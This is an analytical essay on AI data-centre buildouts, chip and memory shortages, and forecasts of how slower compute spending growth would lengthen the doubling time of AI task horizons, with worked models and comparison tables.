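So far, companies mostly aren't waiting to see demand for their newest site before they commit to more spending. *Hyperscalers commit nearly \$2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's share of those commitments at \$811 billion in August. By the end of September, Fitzgerald reports, Google had \$924 billion in purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Companies can also judge demand from their existing sales. Microsoft's cloud revenue, for example, grew 48% in a year (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to \$33.2B*).

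Ordering early doesn't guarantee delivery on time, though. Microsoft spent \$45.2 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, after forecasting more than \$50 billion. It cut its 2026 spending plan because capacity was late, and some of that capacity will arrive only in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports \$45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, a specialist cloud company, moved a revenue target of more than \$4 billion a year into 2027.

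Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. At that pace, the largest site would reach about 5 million in January 2028, but the largest on Epoch AI's June 2026 list for that date, Meta's Hyperion, is listed at 3.7 million. That would be a mild slowdown, but a company could still add a site that isn't on the list, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

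Hyperion is evidence that lead times can shrink. Edelman and Ho expected it to open in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after planning began. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects completion in 2028.

### A 2024 forecast of the limits in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. That growth would lead to a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it.

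| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
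| Latency | not a matter of supply | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

**Power.** Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, on chips that needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise number formats to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

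The public web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 30 times the data should also use 30 times the parameters, which takes 900 times the compute. Epoch AI thought that images and video could roughly triple the supply of data, and left out synthetic data as too speculative.

Latency limits how large a training run can be if it has to finish within months, however many chips the developer owns. A model trains on text in batches and has to finish one batch before starting the next. Larger models take longer per batch. Adding chips lets a developer use larger batches, but beyond a certain size these bring little benefit.

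Epoch AI concluded that $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP was probably feasible, with power likely to run short first and chips second. In its later report, *AI in 2030*, it still expected the trends to continue, and named shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

The forecast for single sites is holding up. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, already reaching the bottom of the range forecast for 2030. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A 6-gigawatt run would need two or three such sites working together, or a much larger campus that nobody has begun to build. A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity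 industry, put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts, which makes linked sites even more likely.

Chip production is also on track, at least for *advanced packaging*, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could package about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2023. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites TrendForce's estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. At that rate, capacity roughly doubles every year, which is at the top of the 30 to 100% annual growth Epoch AI expected for AI chip production.

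A single developer would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents for the 2030 run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If that supply grew only as fast as industry chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 20 million in 2028.

Epoch AI's assumption about how developers use their chips looks weaker. It thought a developer might devote about 80% of its compute to training, but OpenAI recently spent about 5% of its compute budget on final training runs. OpenAI could still concentrate more of its chips on one run for a few months.

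So far, chip components have been a clearer shortage than power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory inside AI chips, then became the bottleneck. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. The 2024 forecast identified packaging and memory as the tightest parts of the chip supply, but it predicted that power would be a bigger problem than chips by 2030, which could still turn out to be right.

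### When prices rise, the same budget buys less

In the growth identity, scarcity appears as lower price-performance. Suppose a component makes up a share $m$ of a data centre's cost and its price rises by a factor $p$. The whole data centre then costs

$$1 + m(p-1)$$

times as much, and compute per dollar falls by the same factor. If memory is 20% of the cost and its price doubles, the cost rises by a factor of 1.2 and a fixed budget buys 17% less compute. That is a loss of 0.26 doublings. Price-performance normally improves by about 0.58 doublings a year, so this one price rise would cancel nearly half a year's progress.

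Microsoft's figures suggest an effect of similar size. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft attributed \$25 billion of its record AI budget to memory* reports that higher prices for memory and other components accounted for \$25 billion of the \$190 billion Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The same equipment would have cost \$165 billion at the old prices. The price increase amounts to a loss of 0.20 doublings, about a third of a normal year's improvement.

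Briefly's *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks* reports an estimate by RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, that extra spending on memory made up about 45% of the expected growth in four large companies' combined capital spending in 2026. Higher prices accounted for about three quarters of that extra spending, or \$98 billion, and therefore for about a third of the total growth. RBC assumed that prices for ordinary memory chips would slightly more than double, and TrendForce has since forecast a much steeper rise for server memory.

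Memory's cost has grown partly because prices have risen and partly because newer chips contain more of it. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. Companies may also have bought early to avoid later price rises, as an analyst quoted by IEEE ComSoc suggested in June. If so, some of the 2026 spending was brought forward from later years.

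Accounting changes make budgets an even less reliable guide to compute. In July, Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending from \$190 billion to about \$175 billion without planning to build any less. It had decided to spread the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15, which under accounting rules moved many future leases out of capital spending.

Tunguz, an investor, reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 chip also rose, from \$2.31 in early March 2026 to \$4.95 six weeks later. These are *spot prices*, which apply to chips rented at short notice. A developer with a long contract keeps paying the agreed price until the contract ends. But Dwarkesh, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, thinks the rise in spot prices probably understates how much more the leading AI companies will have to pay.

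If rising prices cancelled all progress in price-performance, the doubling time in the worked example would lengthen from 7.4 to 8.6 months. Scarcity would have a much larger effect only if it also limited the number of chips or slowed algorithmic research.

### How companies get around shortages

Companies have strong reasons to remove a bottleneck once it becomes expensive. TSMC's expansion has eased the packaging shortage, and the gap between supply and demand is expected to narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the machines that print the circuits. The equipment would still take time to install, but SK Hynix could start before it had earned the money itself.

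Power is another constraint that developers can partly overcome by spending more. When Epoch AI made its forecast, connecting a new power plant to the US grid took five years on average and new transmission lines took about ten, but a gas plant takes less than two years to build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply.

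A data center can generate its own power for much less than it spends on chips. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 costs about \$30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Building and running a gas plant to supply that electricity would add at most about \$6,000, or 20% of the chip's price. By 2030, a dollar should buy eight times as much computing, and each unit of computing should need a quarter of the electricity. A dollar's worth of chips would then use twice as much electricity, raising the added cost to about 40% of the chips' price. Pipelines, permits and a shortage of transformers could still cause delays that more spending can't easily remove.

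New chip suppliers help more with price than with quantity. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's high profit margins make its chips worse value than some other companies' AI chips. Google, which long kept its AI chips for its own data centres, now sells systems that use them. More competition could reduce Nvidia's margins and give buyers more compute for their money. But rival chips need the same scarce parts. Epoch AI says that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

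The same four companies used about 12% of the most advanced processor production, with most of the rest going to phones, computers and networking equipment. For a while they can get more processors by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for new factories. If their needs doubled every year and total production stayed the same, they would be using all of it after about three years, while a new factory takes four to five years to build.

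## What slower spending growth does to the doubling time

If AI spending can grow only as fast as the economy, growth in effective compute must come almost entirely from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Suppose spending in the worked example slows from growing 2.5-fold a year to growing 3% a year, and training runs stop getting longer. Chips still give 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, so training compute grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.4 = 1.44 a year instead of 4.

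| | Before | After, algorithms unaffected | After, algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute growth per year | 4× | 1.44× | 1.44× |
| Algorithmic efficiency growth per year | 3× | 3× | 1.34× |
| Effective compute growth per year | 12× | 4.3× | 1.9× |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 7.4 months | 12.5 months | 28 months |

In the last column, compute growth slows from 2.00 doublings a year to 0.53, about a quarter of its old rate, and growth in algorithmic efficiency slows to a quarter too. The difference between doubling times of 12.5 and 28 months comes entirely from how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

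### The case for a proportional slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues argue for the slower outcome. Their argument has five premises:

1. METR's time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025.
2. Compute for research and development, meaning experiments and final training runs together, also grew at a constant rate.
3. The horizon depends smoothly on effective compute.
4. Algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and on how many ideas researchers have already used up. Labour, whether human or AI, is not what holds it back.
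5. Experiments and final training runs keep constant shares of R&D compute.

For the second premise, they reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. The result is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with nearly the same slope as the line for OpenAI's time horizons.

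Under the fourth premise, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as experimental compute. Under the fifth, experimental and training compute both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute, $g$. Putting both into the growth identity gives the growth rate of the horizon:

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

Both $g_Y$ and $g$ were constant, so the elasticity $\varepsilon$ must have been constant as well, which means that the horizon followed a power law. If it keeps doing so, everything in front of $g$ is a fixed number, and

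$$\frac{\text{future horizon growth}}{\text{past horizon growth}} = \frac{\text{future compute growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}.$$

If compute doubles half as often, for example because it grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon's doubling time is therefore twice as long.

To use this result, a forecaster needs only the two historical growth rates, not $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ or $\beta$. It applies to any starting doubling time. In the slowdown above, compute growth falls by a factor of 3.8, which would lengthen METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 to about 16 months.

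The doubling time can lengthen before spending reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. If companies wait for results before ordering more compute, this delay would halve OpenAI's compute growth by the time it had ten times its 2025 compute. In the worked example, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to 14.8 months.

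The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If algorithms had improved at a steady pace for reasons unrelated to compute, both trends would still have been straight, but a slowdown in compute growth would lengthen the doubling time much less. The test on Llama and Qwen models can't rule this out. It supports a constant elasticity but, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't distinguish their model from others that have one.

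### How long algorithms take to slow down

Algorithmic progress would fall to its new rate gradually, because researchers would still have a large stock of experimental compute that kept growing, though more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because it takes only months when compute grows quickly. But in the 3% case, compute takes almost two years to double, so the transition is slow too.

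The table uses their equation for algorithmic progress with $\lambda = 1$, and assumes that compute growth drops all at once.

| Time since the slowdown | Algorithmic efficiency growth per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0× | 12.5 months |
| 1 year | 1.8× | 19 months |
| 2 years | 1.6× | 22 months |
| 3 years | 1.5× | 24 months |
| 5 years | 1.4× | 26 months |
| Eventually | 1.34× | 28 months |

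Even if Whitfill and colleagues are right, the doubling time starts at 12.5 months and then lengthens towards 28 months. If $\lambda$ is one half, each stage takes twice as long to reach. It would be hard to tell early on which account was correct, because both start with the same doubling time.

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Over five years on the old trend, that horizon would grow 280-fold, to about 20 months of full-time work. If spending slowed but algorithmic progress were unaffected, it would grow 28-fold, to two months. With the gradual slowdown in the table, it would grow 7-fold, to about two weeks.

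### A projection from OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

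OpenAI's models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, they would reach a one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come about two years later.

The projection is meant mainly as an illustration, and its dates already look too late. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. Even at the original pace of one doubling every seven months, a model would reach 167 hours in spring 2028, before most of the expected slowdown in compute. Starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's interval, it would take until early 2029. OpenAI's forecasts are also more than a year old, and outside forecasts of AI spending from that time have turned out far too low. A later slowdown would delay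 harder milestones rather than this one.

### Why harder milestones slip more

Suppose the horizon is $h_0$ when growth slows and its doubling time changes from $T_1$ to $T_2$. A milestone at a longer horizon $h$ arrives late by

$$\text{delay} = (T_2 - T_1)\,\log_2\frac{h}{h_0}.$$

Milestones that models reach before the slowdown aren't delayed. Each doubling after it starts adds the same number of months of delay, so the most distant milestones are delayed the most. In the worked example, each doubling adds 5 months of delay if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and more than 20 months if it eventually slows with compute.

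Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. Time horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than those at 50%, so models reach any given task length at 80% reliability two to two and a half doublings later, and those extra doublings all happen at the slow pace.

The dates in the OpenAI projection fit this formula. Going from a week to a month takes about two doublings, and the delay rises from two years to four. Each doubling therefore adds about a year of delay, which implies a doubling time of around 19 months once compute has slowed.

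A falling elasticity makes the delays much longer. Doubling the horizon takes 2.2 doublings of effective compute at an elasticity of 0.454, and 2.5 at 0.40. The extra 0.3 doublings take one month when effective compute grows 12-fold a year, but almost four months when it grows 1.9-fold. When Whitfill and colleagues used the slightly bent curve from the Llama and Qwen data, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if the elasticity is falling, and as an upper bound if it is rising.

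### Researchers and the research budget

When the model includes researchers, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This smaller cut assumes that companies keep hiring 60% more people every year, which they could hardly afford if their budgets grew 3% a year.

With Whitfill and colleagues' numbers for this version, the doubling time before the slowdown is 8.6 months. It eventually lengthens to about 24 months if hiring continues at its old pace, or to about 37 months if staff can grow only 3% a year, like the budget. The 37-month figure is longer than in the model with compute alone because researchers, unlike chips, don't get cheaper every year. Falling chip prices still help when spending stalls, but compute has only a third of the weight in this version. Human researchers could therefore become the scarcer input, unless AI can do their work.

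### Moving compute between experiments and training

Assuming fixed shares does not change the result if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, or if the company already divides its compute in the best way, with $\lambda/\beta$ units of experimental compute for each unit of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues consider both conditions plausible.

With $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.95, roughly half of R&D compute should go to final training runs, but they made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Moving to an even split would eventually add about 1.5 doublings of effective compute and make the horizon 1.6 times as long. That equals five months of progress at the original pace and 19 months at the slow pace. A company under a spending ceiling would therefore have much more reason to reconsider its split, though it could get this gain only once. OpenAI may have good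 reasons for its current split that the model leaves out. For example, large experiments may reduce the risk of a failed final run.

### Trends that are no longer constant

The first two premises fit the data up to 2025 fairly well, but they fit recent data less well. Most of the capability measures Epoch AI examined have accelerated while training compute has kept growing at its usual rate, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster since early 2026. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, steady compute growth can't keep producing faster progress unless the elasticity rises. Growth in total R&D compute may have sped up even though growth in training compute did not, or some other input may matter more than they assumed. Either way, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from 2018 to 2025 may be a poor guide to the next few years.

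### Would scarcity change the algorithms?

Some methods save more compute in larger runs, so part of the measured progress in algorithms would slow even if researchers invented new methods at the same rate. If 44% of the growth in efficiency comes from larger runs, as in the earlier calculation based on LSTMs, the doubling time after the slowdown is about 16.5 months instead of 12.5.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest why this dependence on scale might not last. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. They had little incentive to look for methods that make better use of a small budget. Years of scarce compute would create that incentive, and algorithmic progress might turn towards smaller runs, as it already does to some extent in universities. Economists call this *directed technical change*.

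The argument for something closer to the 12.5-month case is reasonable but limited. Companies would still need compute to test the new methods, and good methods for small runs may be harder to find than the ones developers have been using.

### Models in which compute matters less

Other models of AI progress depend less on compute. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about international pauses in AI development, makes the pace of progress proportional to the square root of research compute:

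$$\text{pace} = \text{research productivity} \times (\text{research compute})^{1/2}.$$

Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at any given level of capability, because Gan's calibration sets the exponent on research compute to one half. That value is an assumption, not an estimate from data.

His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That period lasts 18 months when compute grows fourfold a year, as in the worked example. His formulas give 26 months if compute grows 1.44-fold a year and 32 months if it doesn't grow.

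These delays are far smaller than the nearly fourfold slowdown in Whitfill and colleagues' model. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on the amount of compute, so a company with a constant supply keeps advancing. AI improvements also make research ten times as productive over the period, which speeds up progress even when compute is flat. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such acceleration. The two models also describe different periods, and Gan's would be a poor guide to a slowdown that came before AI could do most of the engineering.

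### Cutting compute instead of slowing its growth

The forum post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* adapts a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that a sudden tenfold cut in all of a company's R&D compute would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the slow-growth case, the developer reaches the same shortfall gradually, and after two years and three months it has a tenth of the compute it would have had on the old trend.

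The main change to the model concerns how algorithms and compute combine. Many models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by today's algorithmic efficiency. That treats a new method as if it improved computations from years ago. In the adapted model, a new method helps only the compute that the company spends after finding it, so a company with few chips benefits slowly even from excellent ideas. The slowdown after a tenfold cut is then

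$$N = k^{\,1/(1+\beta)} \times 10^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)},$$

where $k$ is the factor by which research effort falls and $\beta$ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas don't get harder to find, progress slows only by $k$. If they get harder very quickly, it slows by the full factor of ten. With Gan's square root, $k$ is 3.2, and with $\beta = 1$ the slowdown is 5.6-fold, close to the post's median.

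The estimate depends heavily on how fast software is improving now, which is the largest source of uncertainty. The estimated effect of experimental compute on research comes from a poll of AI researchers. The post also treats all training as one continuous run, so a company that had to start a new model from scratch would lose more time than the post estimates.

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of a milder policy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI research) by one year.

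A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% cuts its research compute 4.3-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the company returns to its old level in just over a year and then stays about a year behind. If compute grows only 1.44-fold a year, the same cut puts it four years behind. A cap would therefore have a much larger effect after spending growth had slowed, although the effect would be smaller if AI labour could replace some of the lost compute.

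### Unlimited AI labour with limited compute

Even an enormous supply of AI researchers might not remove the dependence on compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a standard economic formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. Let $E$ be experimental compute and $L$ research labour, both measured relative to today. With equal weights, research effort is

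$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is −0.2, unlimited labour makes the $L$ term vanish and leaves $R = 2^5 E = 32E$. The factor of 32 is close to Forethought's figure of about 30 for the maximum speed-up in software progress.

Research effort is then proportional to experimental compute again. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a 30-fold jump in research effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency about 15-fold, equal to four years of progress at the slow pace. After that, the horizon's doubling time would return to 28 months. But the limit of 30 depends on $\rho$, which nobody has estimated well for AI research, and values closer to zero allow a much larger jump.

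### Feedback from AI to research

If AI keeps making research more productive as it improves, it can make up for some of the lost growth in spending. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of this loop as the product of three numbers:

- *The return to research* is how much faster algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research inputs. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
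- *The gain in capability from better algorithms* is about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.
- *The gain in research from better AI* is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort.

Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1, which requires at least their threshold of 15% per ECI point. They estimated 9% by taking Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive and spreading that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At 9%, the loop strength is about 0.6.

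A loop of that strength can't sustain an acceleration by itself, but it turns each 1% gain in effective compute into a total gain of 2.5%, because better research adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. If the strength stayed at 0.6, the 28-month doubling time would fall to about 11 months. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the loop was probably weaker over that period. It has been getting stronger, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

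The loop could weaken if compute for experiments runs short or easy improvements run out. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, their gains roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human experts kept finding improvements. AI might also help with only some of the work. If two necessary steps each take half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, total efficiency only doubles. Such a gain would look like an acceleration for a while and then end.

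If the loop were stronger than 1, there would be no fixed doubling time, because each doubling would come faster than the last until something else held progress back. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden think that once AI had fully automated AI research, software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one. They put about 20% on it compressing more than ten years into less than one. Three years of progress in one would mean an average doubling time of 2.5 months in the worked example, even with no growth in spending. People asked about a nearer date were less confident. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

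### Feedback through economic growth

AI could also raise the spending ceiling by making the economy grow faster. If output grew 30% a year and AI spending kept pace, training compute would grow 1.8-fold a year. The doubling time would be about 11 months if algorithmic progress were unaffected and 17 months if it slowed along with compute growth.

So far there is little sign of such growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years, or about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would hardly change the doubling time.

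### Doubling times in each case

Every case in the table uses an elasticity of 0.454. "Ceiling" means that training runs stop lengthening and spending grows 3% a year, unless the row gives another rate.

| Case | Algorithms | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs keep growing | Improve 3× a year | 7.4 months |
| Two-year spending surge | Improve 3× a year | 5.8 months, then 7.4 |
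| Two-year spending surge | Speed up with compute | Falls towards 4.9 months, then returns to 7.4 |
| Long lead times halve compute growth | Slow with compute | 14.8 months |
| Ceiling | Improve 3× a year | 12.5 months |
| Ceiling | New ideas continue, but gains from larger runs slow | 16.5 months |
| Ceiling | Slow with compute | 12.5 months, lengthening to 28 |
| Ceiling, but AI raises output and spending growth to 30% a year | Between unaffected and slowing with compute | 11 to 17 months |
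| Ceiling, with AI feedback to research at a strength of 0.6 | Slow with compute, but AI speeds up research | About 11 months |
| Ceiling, with self-sustaining feedback | AI speeds up research more with each doubling | No fixed value; it shortens until another limit intervenes |
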